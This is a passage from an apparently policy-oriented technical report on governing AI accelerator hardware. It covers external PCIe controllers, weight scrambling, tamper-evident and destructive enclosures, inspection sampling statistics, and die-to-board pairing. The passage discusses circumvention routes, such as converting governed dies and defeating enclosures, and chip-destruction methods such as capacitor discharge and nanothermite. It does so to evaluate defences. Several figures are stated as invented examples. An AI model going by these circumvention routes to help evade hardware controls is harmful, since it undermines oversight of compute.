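*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a controller to each accelerator's PCIe connection. The controller examines every packet, blocks unauthorized ones, and decrypts or checks sensitive ones. Matching software on the server handles the other end, so customers' programs and the accelerators' drivers don't need to change. The prototype worked with three Nvidia GPUs and with accelerators from two younger companies, Tenstorrent and Enflame. It slowed language models by 0.05 to 5.67 per cent. This is good evidence that one external controller design can serve chips from several makers, including start-ups, although *ccAI* also relies on security features in the server's processor.

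Dedicated hardware is important for this performance. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) describes two arrangements for encrypting traffic. The first encrypted it in software on the server, which required three copies and four rounds of encryption or decryption per transfer and, in simulation, added an average of 49 times the normal running time. The second used hardware encryption on the connections and added only 0.7 times the normal running time, but it requires each accelerator to have an unforgeable identity, which a die without secrets cannot provide.

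None of the external controllers binds a die. Dhar and colleagues say that a physical attacker could bypass theirs by connecting the unprotected machines directly, so they put those machines inside a secure physical perimeter. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs. In three, including HETEE and ccAI, the encryption module is in separate hardware on the connection to the accelerator, and in four more it is elsewhere on the accelerator's board. All seven modules would stay behind if someone removed the accelerator's package. One of the seven is ITX, Microsoft's design for Graphcore's chip, so even an accelerator with a well-developed security design can lose that protection when it is removed from its board.

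### Protecting a model and governing a die

Encryption makes the weights of a particular model impossible to reproduce, but the die doesn't need those weights. It will multiply any numbers that a new board supplies, including the weights that some developers publish. The ccAI tests, for example, used Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download. The third premise of the reproducible-inputs argument is therefore false only for the protected model.

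Who is still constrained depends on what they wanted the die for:

| Holder of a removed die | What they lose | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Thief seeking one company's model | The model, unless they find another copy | Run other models |
| Company that relies on a protected model | That model on its own hardware | Run an open model |
| Group that wants to run or adapt an open model | Nothing | Everything it planned |
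| Developer with its own plain copy of the weights | A place in the encrypted cluster | Run and retrain its model elsewhere |
| State that has converted thousands of dies | A place in governed clusters | Build a separate cluster and train new models |

Petrie and Aarne suggest using encryption to restrict a training run to a fixed set of accelerators. A die removed from its guarantee processor could not join that set, which matters most to someone who has only a few such dies. Ungoverned dies can still exchange unencrypted data with one another, so a state that converts enough of them can build its own cluster with network equipment and software, which are expensive but do not depend on anyone's keys.

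Access to protected models could still discourage conversion for profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accelerator earns $3 an hour running a protected model and $2 running the best open one. Over a year of continuous use, removing it from its board would cost the owner $8,760 in lost income, more than three times the $2,800 that conversion added in the earlier example. If open models improved until the gap was 20 cents an hour, the loss would fall to $1,752. This incentive would do little to deter someone who wants to do a training run that the rules forbid.

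The two aims also differ in how many failures are acceptable. One compromised board is enough to leak a model, whereas escaping a licensing rule may require compromising thousands of dies. An enclosure that fails once in a thousand attempts could therefore be excellent for governing dies but inadequate for protecting a valuable model.

Encryption may satisfy a developer because it protects the model, but it does not give a regulator control of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about trusted execution environments, which can provide evidence of what software an accelerator ran but do not stop its owner from running other software outside them.

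### Weights that stay in the array

Someone who removes a digital accelerator from its board normally does not get the protected model, because the chip's working memory soon loses its contents without power. An analog in-memory chip with non-volatile cells retains the model without power, so someone who removes the chip can run the model on another suitable board.

How much of a model a thief gets by stealing one die depends on the size of the model and how many weights the die holds. The hypothetical chip from the calibration example has 64 crossbars with 256 columns each. If each crossbar also has 256 rows, the chip holds about 4.2 million weights, enough for a small image-recognition model. A language model with 70 billion weights would fill nearly 17,000 such chips, so one stolen die would contain only a fragment of it.

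Ordinary encryption doesn't suit these arrays because the cells do the multiplication themselves, so their conductances must correspond to the real weights. If the cells held AES-encrypted values, the chip would have to decrypt and rewrite them before every session, then encrypt them again afterwards. This would take time, wear out the cells and leave plain weights in the array if the power failed during a session.

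The guarantee processor could avoid the rewriting by scrambling the weights. It would store the rows of each crossbar in a secret order and rearrange the inputs to match, so the sums would still be correct. The order is the key and would stay in the guarantee processor. A crossbar with 256 rows has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders, far too many to try. But someone with sample data might recover the order gradually by testing which arrangements improve the results. Anyone who could watch the input wires on a working board could also learn the order directly, so this scheme needs the enclosure too.

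The guarantee processor could hide the values as well. Suppose it adds a secret amount *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ to the weight in row *i* and column *j*. The output of column *j* then becomes

*y*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *y*ⱼ is the correct result and *x*ᵢ is the input on row *i*. To remove the extra term from all 256 columns, the guarantee processor needs 512 multiplications, compared with the 65,536 that the crossbar performs. The secret numbers *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the key, and they too remain off the die.

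A pattern this regular would be fairly easy to detect and remove. Adding more patterns of the same kind would hide the weights better, but each one requires another 512 multiplications. With 128 patterns, the guarantee processor would do as much arithmetic as the crossbar, and the analog chip would serve no purpose. The added amounts also use up part of each cell's limited range, which makes the results less accurate.

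Published designs for digital memory that computes keep the secret in two other places. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* proposes multi-party computation as a way to use untrusted memory. In a simple version, a trusted processor splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, gives one part to the memory and keeps the other. The memory holds no key, and its part alone reveals nothing about the number, but the processor has to do some of the computation. *YAVIN* instead sets up shared keys between a trusted part of the processor and a trusted part of the memory, which then encrypt the data that passes between them. This requires security functions in the memory itself, so a maker could not add it to a finished die.

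The board could also erase the weights when someone cuts the power or opens the enclosure. If writing one cell took a microsecond (an invented figure), overwriting all 4.2 million cells one at a time would take 4.2 seconds, and writing to the 64 crossbars in parallel would take about 66 milliseconds. The board would need enough stored energy to finish. Overwriting a well-chosen fraction of the cells might ruin the model in less time.

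Scrambling and erasure can both keep a thief from using the model in a stolen analog die. Neither damages the array, so a new owner who can supply the programming voltage can write another model into the same cells.

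## Enclosures that detect removal or destroy the die

An enclosure can protect the wires on a board and also counter removal of the die. With a tamper-evident enclosure, inspectors can find the units with missing dies. If the die holds no secrets, a tamper-responsive enclosure has to ruin the die to prevent its reuse.

### Seals, meshes and regular signals

A tamper-evident seal is a fastening designed to show a visible trace if someone opens and recloses it. Nuclear inspectors use such seals with cameras that record around the clock. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, especially since data centres usually have cameras already. They estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and could lead to deployment within one to three years.

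Some Cold War seals could reportedly be broken. Petrie and Aarne answer that breaking one seal is much easier than breaking those on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests embedding components in materials that are hard to work with. That would hinder workshops like those that convert gaming cards, which depend on repeating the same quick job.

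A conductive mesh consists of one or more thin wires folded back and forth through the enclosure's wall so that a tool can hardly pass through without disturbing them. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and raises an alarm when the reading changes. One well-known mesh protects IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that keep cryptographic keys secure. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, reports that this mesh's tracks run through four layers, are at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer, and follow a different pattern in each device. A hard, opaque resin covers the whole mesh.

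Radio waves can similarly protect a larger space. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system in which antennas inside a case measure how radio waves travel between them. Opening the case, moving a cable or inserting a needle changes the measurement. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that this approach covered an entire 19-inch server and detected needles less than a millimetre thick. Moving fans disturb the signal, but an adjustable reflecting surface inside the case made detection more sensitive and robust. Petrie and Aarne caution that the original tests used only metallic probes.

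An electronic sensor leaves no mark that an inspector can see, so the enclosure has to report what it measures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate any accelerator that fails to send one. The guarantee processor could sign each signal together with a fresh nonce from the inspectors, to prevent an owner from replaying old signals. If the enclosure detects that it has been opened, it erases the signing key and the signals stop.

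A unit can also fail to send its signal for innocent reasons, such as a loose cable or a power cut. If, for illustration, this happened to one unit in a thousand each day, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 cases a day. The owner could resolve most of them by reconnecting the unit, which would then sign a new message with its old key.

### Covers that serve as a key

A mesh that raises an alarm needs power at all times, even in a warehouse. A cover whose electrical properties form a PUF can be switched off, because damage to the cover will show at the next start. The design by Immler and colleagues works like this:

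1. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances between the electrodes in the cover's mesh. They differ slightly from one cover to the next.
2. The circuit derives a key from the measurements and encrypts the device's secrets with it. It stores correction data for later use but not the key.
3. At each start, the circuit checks the mesh for broken or touching wires, measures the capacitances again and uses the correction data to recover the key.
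4. If somebody has cut into the cover, enough measurements change that the circuit cannot recover the key, and the secrets stay encrypted.
5. While the device runs, faster sensors watch for an intrusion and erase the key if they detect one.

The last step is necessary because deriving a key can take seconds, and Petrie and Aarne note that stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds.

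Immler and colleagues built the cover from ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can make. They evaluated 115 covers and ran sample attacks and environmental tests. Their test device used a cover 14 centimetres square, large enough for a board with several chips. They aimed for reasonable security at moderate cost rather than absolute security, and considered only openings at least 0.3 millimetres wide. The work shows that the principle is practical for electronics with ordinary power consumption, but does not establish whether such a cover would suit an AI accelerator.

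The cover has to react to a small hole but tolerate aging and changes in temperature and humidity, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma". Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculate in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* that a practical cover needs at least 459 separate capacitances for its key to reach the common security level of 128 bits.

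The usual reliability target is for key recovery to fail less than once in a million attempts, or even once in a billion. If 100,000 enclosures each started once a day, the looser target would allow about 36 failures a year and the stricter one about one every 27 years. A failure caused by noise might disappear at the next attempt, but one caused by ageing would probably come back.

A PUF cover is only tamper-evident for a die that holds no secrets. Cutting the cover open destroys the key derived from it, so the attacker loses whatever that key protected and the guarantee processor can no longer sign its "all OK" signals, but the die still works.

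### How many units to inspect

Inspectors don't have to check every unit. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 governed dies are gone and inspectors examine 300 units at random. Each unit has a 99 per cent chance of being intact, so the chance of finding at least one that is not is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

In general, if a share *f* of the dies is missing and inspectors check *n* units, the chance is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The result depends heavily on how many dies are missing:

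| Dies missing from 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | About 30 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

For a given share of missing dies, the size of the fleet hardly matters. A random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing die whether 100 are missing from 10,000 or 10,000 from a million. Sampling is therefore likely to catch someone who converts a substantial share of a fleet, but it can easily miss the removal of a few dies, which would be of little use for the largest training runs. Repeated inspections make small losses easier to detect, because an empty unit stays empty. If ten dies were missing from a fleet of 10,000, a new random sample of 300 every month would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year.

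These figures hold only if the inspectors choose the units, the owner has no time to prepare, and the inspectors recognise every opened enclosure. If they recognised only half, the chance in the first example would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. The inspectors also need a rule for units the owner reports as lost or scrapped. They could treat any unit the owner cannot produce as opened, or require the owner to hand over the remains.

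A covert adversary has to weigh the gain from the dies against the chance of discovery and the penalty. If 100 dies were, hypothetically, worth $1 million to a company, a 95 per cent chance of discovery would make the theft unprofitable if the penalty exceeded about $1.05 million. For ten dies worth $100,000, a single inspection would deter the company only if the penalty exceeded about $385,000.

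But discovering a removal does not recover the dies, which may already be running elsewhere, and a die without security cannot reveal where it is. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor continuously. If inspectors came every three months, a die could run on an ungoverned board for almost three months before they could notice. The risk of discovery would not deter an overt adversary.

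### Why erasing keys is not enough

Most tamper-responsive enclosures protect secrets by erasing them when someone opens the enclosure. This is useful for a guarantee processor because nobody can then use an opened unit to make false claims. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests also deleting a key that the GPU needs to start. That works only if the GPU itself checks for the key before starting, which a die without security circuits cannot do.

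The same paper mentions deleting the calibration values of the chip's input and output connections. A new owner might be able to measure these values again, as with the calibration data of a photonic die.

Evidence that an enclosure protects keys does not show that it can keep a die from being reused. Someone who opens a cryptographic coprocessor gains nothing if the keys are gone, even if the chips still work. But an accelerator die can be reused without any keys, so the enclosure has to damage the die before anyone can take it out.

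### Ways to ruin a die

Petrie and Aarne list three possible methods but do not report testing any of them on an accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* states that existing protections in general have had little testing on the powerful chips used for AI training. The effect of each method on a photonic or analog die therefore has to be inferred from how these dies work.

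**Capacitor discharge.** Large capacitors charge while the accelerator runs. If the enclosure detects that it has been opened, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy it. This requires no change to the die, so it is the natural choice for a finished product.

Chips have protection against static electricity, but a capacitor can deliver far more energy than a static discharge. For example, a 1,000-microfarad capacitor charged to 50 volts stores 1.25 joules, while a common static-electricity test releases about 0.0002 joules. Spreading the damage widely enough is harder. Manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with some faulty blocks switched off, so a surge that ruined only a tenth of the blocks might leave a usable processor.

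The channels that carry light on a photonic die have no electrical parts to burn out, but the surge could make the die useless by destroying its heaters, modulators and photodiodes. In a machine like Heidelberg's, the surge would have to reach many of these parts through separate connections. In a package like Lightmatter's or Lightelligence's, it might destroy the control electronics and leave the photonic die intact, though the new owner would then have to separate the two and attach new electronics.

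An analog in-memory die may be easier to ruin. If the board supplies the higher voltage used to write weights, that supply already reaches the cells, and an excessive pulse could damage the cells or the circuits that select them. A weaker pulse might only change the weights, which the new owner could rewrite.

**Antifuses.** An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when a circuit applies a high voltage. The designer would scatter thousands or millions of them across the chip and make its operation depend on their pattern. If someone opened the enclosure, it would close many of the antifuses at once. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar with microscopic fuses.

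Petrie and Aarne consider antifuses highly effective but unsuitable for retrofitting, because they must be designed into the die. If a photonic die has no logic to check a pattern of bits, its designer could instead put a fuse in each modulator's supply line, or an antifuse that short-circuits the modulator. But a maker willing to redesign a digital or analog die could probably also add a root of trust or antifuse-based licences, which would bind the die without having to destroy it explosively or electrically when the enclosure is opened.

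**Reactive material.** Nanothermite consists of very small particles that release intense heat when they react. A small electrical pulse could ignite a thin layer of it on the chip and destroy the circuits. Most of the energy is in the material, so the enclosure needs to store only enough electricity for the pulse.

This method depends least on what the die does, because enough heat would ruin the metal wiring and contacts of a photonic or analog die as well as a digital one. However, Petrie and Aarne call it more experimental than the other two. The layer also has to touch the die, where it could obstruct cooling or optical fibres. A data centre would also have to satisfy fire and transport rules for thousands of units containing it.

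*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites published work on destroying chips with nanothermite and with high voltages that break individual transistors. It also mentions releasing acid onto the silicon and using a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip. Makers could test any of these methods cheaply on dies that had already failed quality control, provided they measured how much of each die still worked afterwards.

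Researchers have also built self-destruction into chips. James reports in *Self-destructing circuits could help defend against attacks* that a University of Vermont team has developed a mechanism that can make hardware useless. IEEE Spectrum describes a scheme from the International Solid-State Circuits Conference that destroys a chip's fingerprint, or physically unclonable function (PUF). This may be the Vermont mechanism. Destroying the fingerprint would disable a chip that needs it to start, but a die with no security has no fingerprint to destroy.

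The response can discourage conversion for profit without working every time. In the earlier invented example, an accelerator cost $10,000, removal $200 and a new board $1,500. Suppose ungoverned accelerators are for sale at $40,000. Conversion would then cost more than buying one if the response ruined more than about 74 per cent of dies. A state that cannot buy accelerators at any price might accept much heavier losses. If it had 100,000 governed units and the response failed in 5 per cent of them, it would still get 5,000 working dies.

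### Power in storage and transit

A key held in volatile memory is lost when the battery runs out, but destroying a die takes energy. The enclosure would therefore have to destroy the die before the battery ran too low to do so, or the die would be left unprotected. With this design, an owner who left a unit in storage for too long would lose a working accelerator.

The battery must also fit in the available space and still last long enough. A 1 ampere-hour battery supplying 20 microamperes would last about 5.7 years, ignoring self-discharge. That is very little current for a circuit that must take sensitive measurements and keep capacitors charged, and drawing ten times as much would reduce the battery's life to about seven months. A unit in a data centre can use outside power most of the time, so the battery matters mainly during outages, storage and transport.

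Transport is a particular problem because protection has to begin at the factory. Immler and colleagues report that makers typically send battery-backed modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, since heat and vibration can cause false alarms. IBM specified one of its coprocessors for use only between 10 and 35 degrees Celsius. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests supplying power throughout the journey and compares this to refrigerated transport.

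A PUF cover needs no battery, but it cannot destroy anything while the unit is unpowered. Somebody who opened the unit in that state would not get the key but would still get the die. A destructive enclosure therefore needs stored energy even if a PUF protects the secrets.

### Heat and repair

Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, and all of it has to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe either placing the protective layer between the chip and its cooler or putting both inside the enclosure.

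A layer under the cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, covering 1,700 square millimetres (the area of two of the largest dies), would make the chip run about 235 degrees hotter if it were ordinary plastic that conducts 0.3 watts per metre per degree. A material that conducts 5 watts per metre per degree would reduce the difference to about 14 degrees. An ordinary flexible circuit board is mostly plastic, so a cover like the one that Immler and colleagues built could not simply go between the chip and the cooler.

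If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it and radio sensors that would detect a change in the foam's shape. For liquid, the pipes could run through a protected opening, or the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

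A bigger enclosure around a tray or a whole rack makes these problems easier to solve and needs less adaptation to each accelerator. But it also contains more parts that can fail. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to confirmed hardware problems. If each accelerator had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure.

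Operators could install spare accelerators so that they never have to open the rack. At the same failure rate, a rack would have to start with about 88 accelerators to have 72 left after four years, on average. That is 22 per cent more hardware, well above the 5 per cent added cost that Petrie and Aarne guess regulation could justify. Spares also suit some networks better than others. Nvidia's rack connects its accelerators through central switches, so it can do without a failed one fairly easily, but a failure in the grid that links Google's processors disrupts the routes between the others.

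The other answer is to let authorized technicians disarm and open the enclosure, but anyone who stole or bought the means to disarm it could take the dies out intact. Requiring several parties to approve each opening, with an inspector present, would reduce this risk but slow every repair. An enclosure around a single package needs no disarming if its owner replaces failed units rather than repairing them, since a failed die is of little use to anyone.

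### False alarms

With a destructive response, every false alarm destroys a good die. If 0.1 per cent of units had a false alarm each year (an invented rate), a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 dies. At $10,000 each, the annual loss would be $1 million, or $10 for every unit in the fleet. At the same rate, Meta's 54-day training run on 16,000 accelerators would have lost two or three dies, a small addition to its 466 interruptions.

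Independent false alarms at this rate would be tolerable, but the rate depends on how the sensors work together. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one part. With ten such sensors per unit, each with the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, the fleet would lose nearly 1,000 dies a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses but give an attacker fewer sensors to defeat.

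As a compromise, the enclosure could erase the keys when any sensor trips but destroy the die only when several do. Inspectors could give a unit new keys after a false alarm. This fails if an attacker can remove the die after tripping only one sensor, so the enclosure would need enough layers that an attacker would trip several sensors, one after another, before reaching the die.

False alarms with a shared cause are more dangerous. A cooling failure could heat every unit in a building at once, and batteries from a faulty batch could all fail in the same month. If temperature alone could trigger destruction, one broken pump might ruin thousands of accelerators. So an extreme temperature should probably only erase keys and shut the accelerator down, and destruction should require evidence of a breach.

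An attacker might also set off the tamper response deliberately. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and response system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, even with a stolen signing key or a malicious firmware update. A saboteur inside the data centre could still destroy an accelerator by attacking its enclosure, but someone with that access could also damage the hardware in other ways.

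### Certification and state attackers

The best-known test of such enclosures is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. Level 4 is the highest of its four levels. The current version is FIPS 140-3. Under NIST's transition timetable, the remaining certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list in September 2026, so a new enclosure for accelerators would have to qualify under FIPS 140-3.

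In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. They did not distinguish between the two versions of the standard, so fewer than four may hold a current certificate. Neither company has published much about its physical defences.

A higher certification level does not always mean a stronger enclosure. Immler and colleagues examined an HP module certified at both level 3 and level 4. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range. More importantly for a die without secrets, the standard concerns protecting keys, so a level 4 certificate would not show that an enclosure could destroy the processor inside it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests extending the standard to suit high-performance hardware. Such an extension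 could test how many dies still work after their enclosures are opened.

Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. They mention an attack that broke an older IBM coprocessor, but it exploited the software, not the enclosure. They still conclude that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. They find it hard to estimate the cost per device, which determines whether a state could free a whole fleet.

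Ansari is less worried about tampering with large numbers of chips. He argues that even a state could not plausibly probe or alter thousands of chips one by one, and that a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing is the more serious threat. But his argument concerns delicate work on the chips themselves. Removing a whole package after defeating the enclosure may be much easier to repeat, especially if every unit has the same weakness.

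Design changes would limit how long a successful method of defeating an enclosure remains useful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that accelerators last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two years, and each generation could correct the weaknesses of the last. But accelerators already in use would keep those weaknesses, and they are the ones a state would have if it abandoned a treaty.

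## Pairing a die with one board

An enclosure has to work at the moment someone removes the die. Pairing is meant to restrict the die afterwards by tying it to one board. Pairing can take three forms. People can check the die against a record of which die belongs on which board. In a board-side check, the guarantee processor measures the die and rejects any die it does not recognize. In a die-side check, the die does not start on the wrong board. Only a die-side check restricts a die that has been removed from its board, and a die without security circuits cannot perform one.

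### Serial numbers and platform certificates

The simplest record is a list of serial numbers. According to Lenovo, Intel's and AMD's server processors carry a serial number in fuses on the die, which the factory sets permanently. Software can read the number on a running machine. It is unique only within one processor series, so the list would have to include the series too.

A die without such fuses has no number to read. The module around it may have one, but if the number is stored in a memory chip on the module, it will stay the same after someone swaps the die. Printing on the package isn't reliable either. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022) describes "remarking", in which a seller changes a chip's markings to pass off a cheap grade as an expensive one. Someone could do the same to hide a die's origin.

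A platform certificate is a more formal record. It is a digitally signed list of a computer's components, usually bound to a security chip on the main board. The buyer compares the list with the machine that arrives. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that supply-chain checks help show whether anyone has altered a machine between the factory and the customer's data centre. Some systems also lock the machine's startup until someone enters a secret that only the manufacturer and the customer know.

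These checks protect an honest buyer from a dishonest courier. Under a licensing rule, they would have to continue after delivery, and the results would have to go to the authorizer instead of the owner. The signature proves that nobody has altered the list, but the machine may have changed since the maker signed it.

A component can give better evidence of its identity if it holds a private key, because a well-protected key is much harder to copy than a serial number. Dell's *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2024) describes a management controller that checks the identity certificates of parts such as network cards and alerts the user if a check fails. But this requires a key inside the component, so it also doesn't work for a die that holds no secrets.

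### Fingerprints that need no extra circuit

Even a die that cannot report an ID number has small manufacturing differences that can identify it. According to Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, a chip used this way should give the same response when conditions change, and other chips of the same design should give different ones. A physical unclonable function (PUF) that accepts only one or a few fixed inputs is enough to identify a die.

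Readings shift with the environment, so they are never perfectly repeatable. This makes it easier to recognise a die than to derive an encryption key from it. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (Shamsoshoara, Korenda and colleagues, 2019) points out that identification can tolerate some errors, but one wrong bit makes a key useless.

Accelerators have several features that could serve as fingerprints:

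- **Path delays.** Signals take slightly different times to cross the same circuit on different dies. The guarantee processor could run a fixed calculation at rising clock speeds and note which results go wrong first. This requires some control over the chip's internal clock.
- **Analog errors.** Each column of an analog in-memory chip has its own offset and gain. The memory cells vary too, but their contents change whenever the owner loads a new model, so the errors of the amplifiers and converters make a steadier fingerprint. If the converters are on a neighbouring die, the fingerprint identifies that die instead.
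- **Optical response.** The interferometers in a photonic mesh have different phases when their heaters are off. Measuring the light at each output, at several wavelengths, would capture many of these differences. In a machine like Heidelberg's, the reading would also include errors from the external amplifiers, so replacing an amplifier could change the fingerprint.

Knechtel rates optical PUFs above electronic ones because their responses can be chaotic and nonlinear. That assessment concerns purpose-made optical tokens, some of which contain randomly placed particles. A photonic processor must respond in a regular way to do arithmetic, so it may not share this advantage.

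Makers of analog and photonic dies already measure most of these differences during calibration, so recording a fingerprint would add little work. However, a register of complete calibration files would expose data that makers might want to withhold.

### How a board recognises its die

A board-side check could work like this:

1. At the factory, the maker measures the die several times and converts the readings into bits. One bit might record which of two neighbouring columns has the larger offset. Comparing neighbours cancels part of the effect of temperature, because both warm up together.
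2. The maker stores the typical result in the guarantee processor's protected memory and sends a copy to a register. This step is called enrolment.
3. At each start, the guarantee processor measures the die again and counts the bits that differ from the stored result.
4. If the count is at or below a threshold, the accelerator may start. If it is above the threshold, the guarantee processor keeps the accelerator off and reports a mismatch.

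A low threshold causes false rejections, in which the board refuses its own die. A high one causes false acceptances, in which it admits another die. Suppose the fingerprint has *n* bits and the threshold is *t*. Each bit differs with probability *p* when the guarantee processor measures the right die again, and with probability *q* when it measures a different die. If the bits are independent, the two error rates are

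false rejection = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all *k* above *t*,

false acceptance = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *t*,

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of *n*.

As an invented example, take a fingerprint of 256 bits. Two different dies disagree on half of them on average. A new die disagrees with its own record on 10 per cent, and a hot or ageing die on 20 per cent. False rejections of a new die are then negligible at every threshold in the table, but those of an ageing die are not:

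| Threshold | Ageing die rejected by its own board | Different die accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2.1% | 2 in 10¹⁶ |
| 80 bits | 7 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 96 bits | 3 in 100 billion | 1 in 26,000 |

If 100,000 boards with ageing dies each started once a day, a threshold of 64 bits would cause about 2,100 false rejections daily, and a threshold of 80 bits would cause fewer than one. The guarantee processor could track slow ageing by updating its stored fingerprint after each successful match, though a unit that spent years in storage might still need a technician.

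Real fingerprints may perform worse, because dies from the same wafer can resemble one another. If the fingerprints of two dies differed in only 40 per cent of their bits, the chance of accepting the wrong die at a threshold of 80 would rise from one in a billion to about one in 430. A maker would therefore need to measure both error rates for its own product, on many dies, across the full range of temperatures and after accelerated ageing.

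### Keeping foreign dies out

A board-side check prevents some kinds of cheating. An owner cannot replace a good accelerator with a broken one and report the board as intact. An owner also cannot put a smuggled die on a governed board to gain access to protected models.

The check also helps detect an empty board that keeps requesting licences. If every request must include a new fingerprint measurement, the authorizer gets evidence that the die is still there. An owner might build a device that imitates the recorded response. Choosing test inputs at random from a large set would make this harder, but Knechtel warns that machine learning can model, and so clone, most electronic PUFs. The measurement wires would also need an enclosure.

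The fingerprint check does not affect the die after it leaves its original board, because the guarantee processor, which stores the fingerprint and makes the comparison, stays on that board. A new board does not have to measure anything. The die never uses its fingerprint to decide whether to run, so the reproducible-inputs argument still applies in full.

Pairing also makes repairs harder for honest owners. Whoever replaces a failed die has to enrol the new one, presumably with the authorizer's approval, or the governed board will reject it.

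### AMD's Platform Secure Boot

Die-side checks are already in commercial use. AMD's Platform Secure Boot can tie a processor to the computer maker that first installed it. *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, from the server review site ServeTheHome, explains how this affects the second-hand trade. ServeTheHome came across the feature in 2018, when a processor it had tried in a Dell machine no longer worked in its other test systems.

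Khatri and Phelps (2019), in *Defense in-depth*, a Dell technical note, and IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) describe how the processor starts. Together with AMD's statement to ServeTheHome and the account by Bartock and colleagues, they give this sequence:

1. AMD ships the processor unlocked. When it first starts on a board that has the feature enabled, one-time fuses in the processor permanently bind it to the computer maker's firmware-signing key.
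2. At every later start, a small security processor in the same package runs first and holds the main cores in reset.
3. Beginning with code that nobody can alter, the security processor checks AMD's root key, then the computer maker's key, then the first part of the maker's firmware.
4. If all the checks succeed, it releases the main cores. If one fails, it shuts the system down.

This still works after the processor is removed from its board because the parts that make the decision are all in the processor. The fuses store the key, the unalterable code starts the check, and the security processor can stop the main cores from running. Fuses alone would not work, because some circuit has to read them and act on the result. A die with a small processor but no permanent memory would have no stored key to check the new board's firmware against.

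HPE, another server maker, by contrast told ServeTheHome that its root of trust is in its own management controller on the board, and that it does not permanently store its key in AMD's processors. Its servers still reject altered firmware, but their processors can be moved to any other maker's board that accepts them. Like HPE's controller, a guarantee processor beside a die without security can reject altered firmware but cannot stop the die from being moved to another board that accepts it.

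### One maker or one board

Dell describes the feature inconsistently. *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* advertises it as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps". Dell's white paper first describes a bond with a specific motherboard, then says the processor is locked to the signing key "rather than the motherboard". AMD's statement supports the second description, since a locked processor works on any board that uses the same key. An owner can therefore reuse a processor on another such board when its original board fails.

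Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* notes that the lock deters thieves only if they don't use machines from the same maker. A licensing rule may not need a tighter lock. If every board that uses a given key has a working guarantee processor, a die locked to that key can move between boards and remain governed. However, a single board design with the same key and no working guarantee processor would allow every die locked to that key to run ungoverned.

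Locking a die to one board would close that gap, but if the die could never move to another board, it would be lost when its board failed. To use invented figures, if 2 per cent of boards in a fleet of 100,000 failed each year, the owner would lose 2,000 good dies a year, worth $20 million at $10,000 each. The authorizer could approve new pairings, but one-time fuses allow only as many changes as the designer has provided for.

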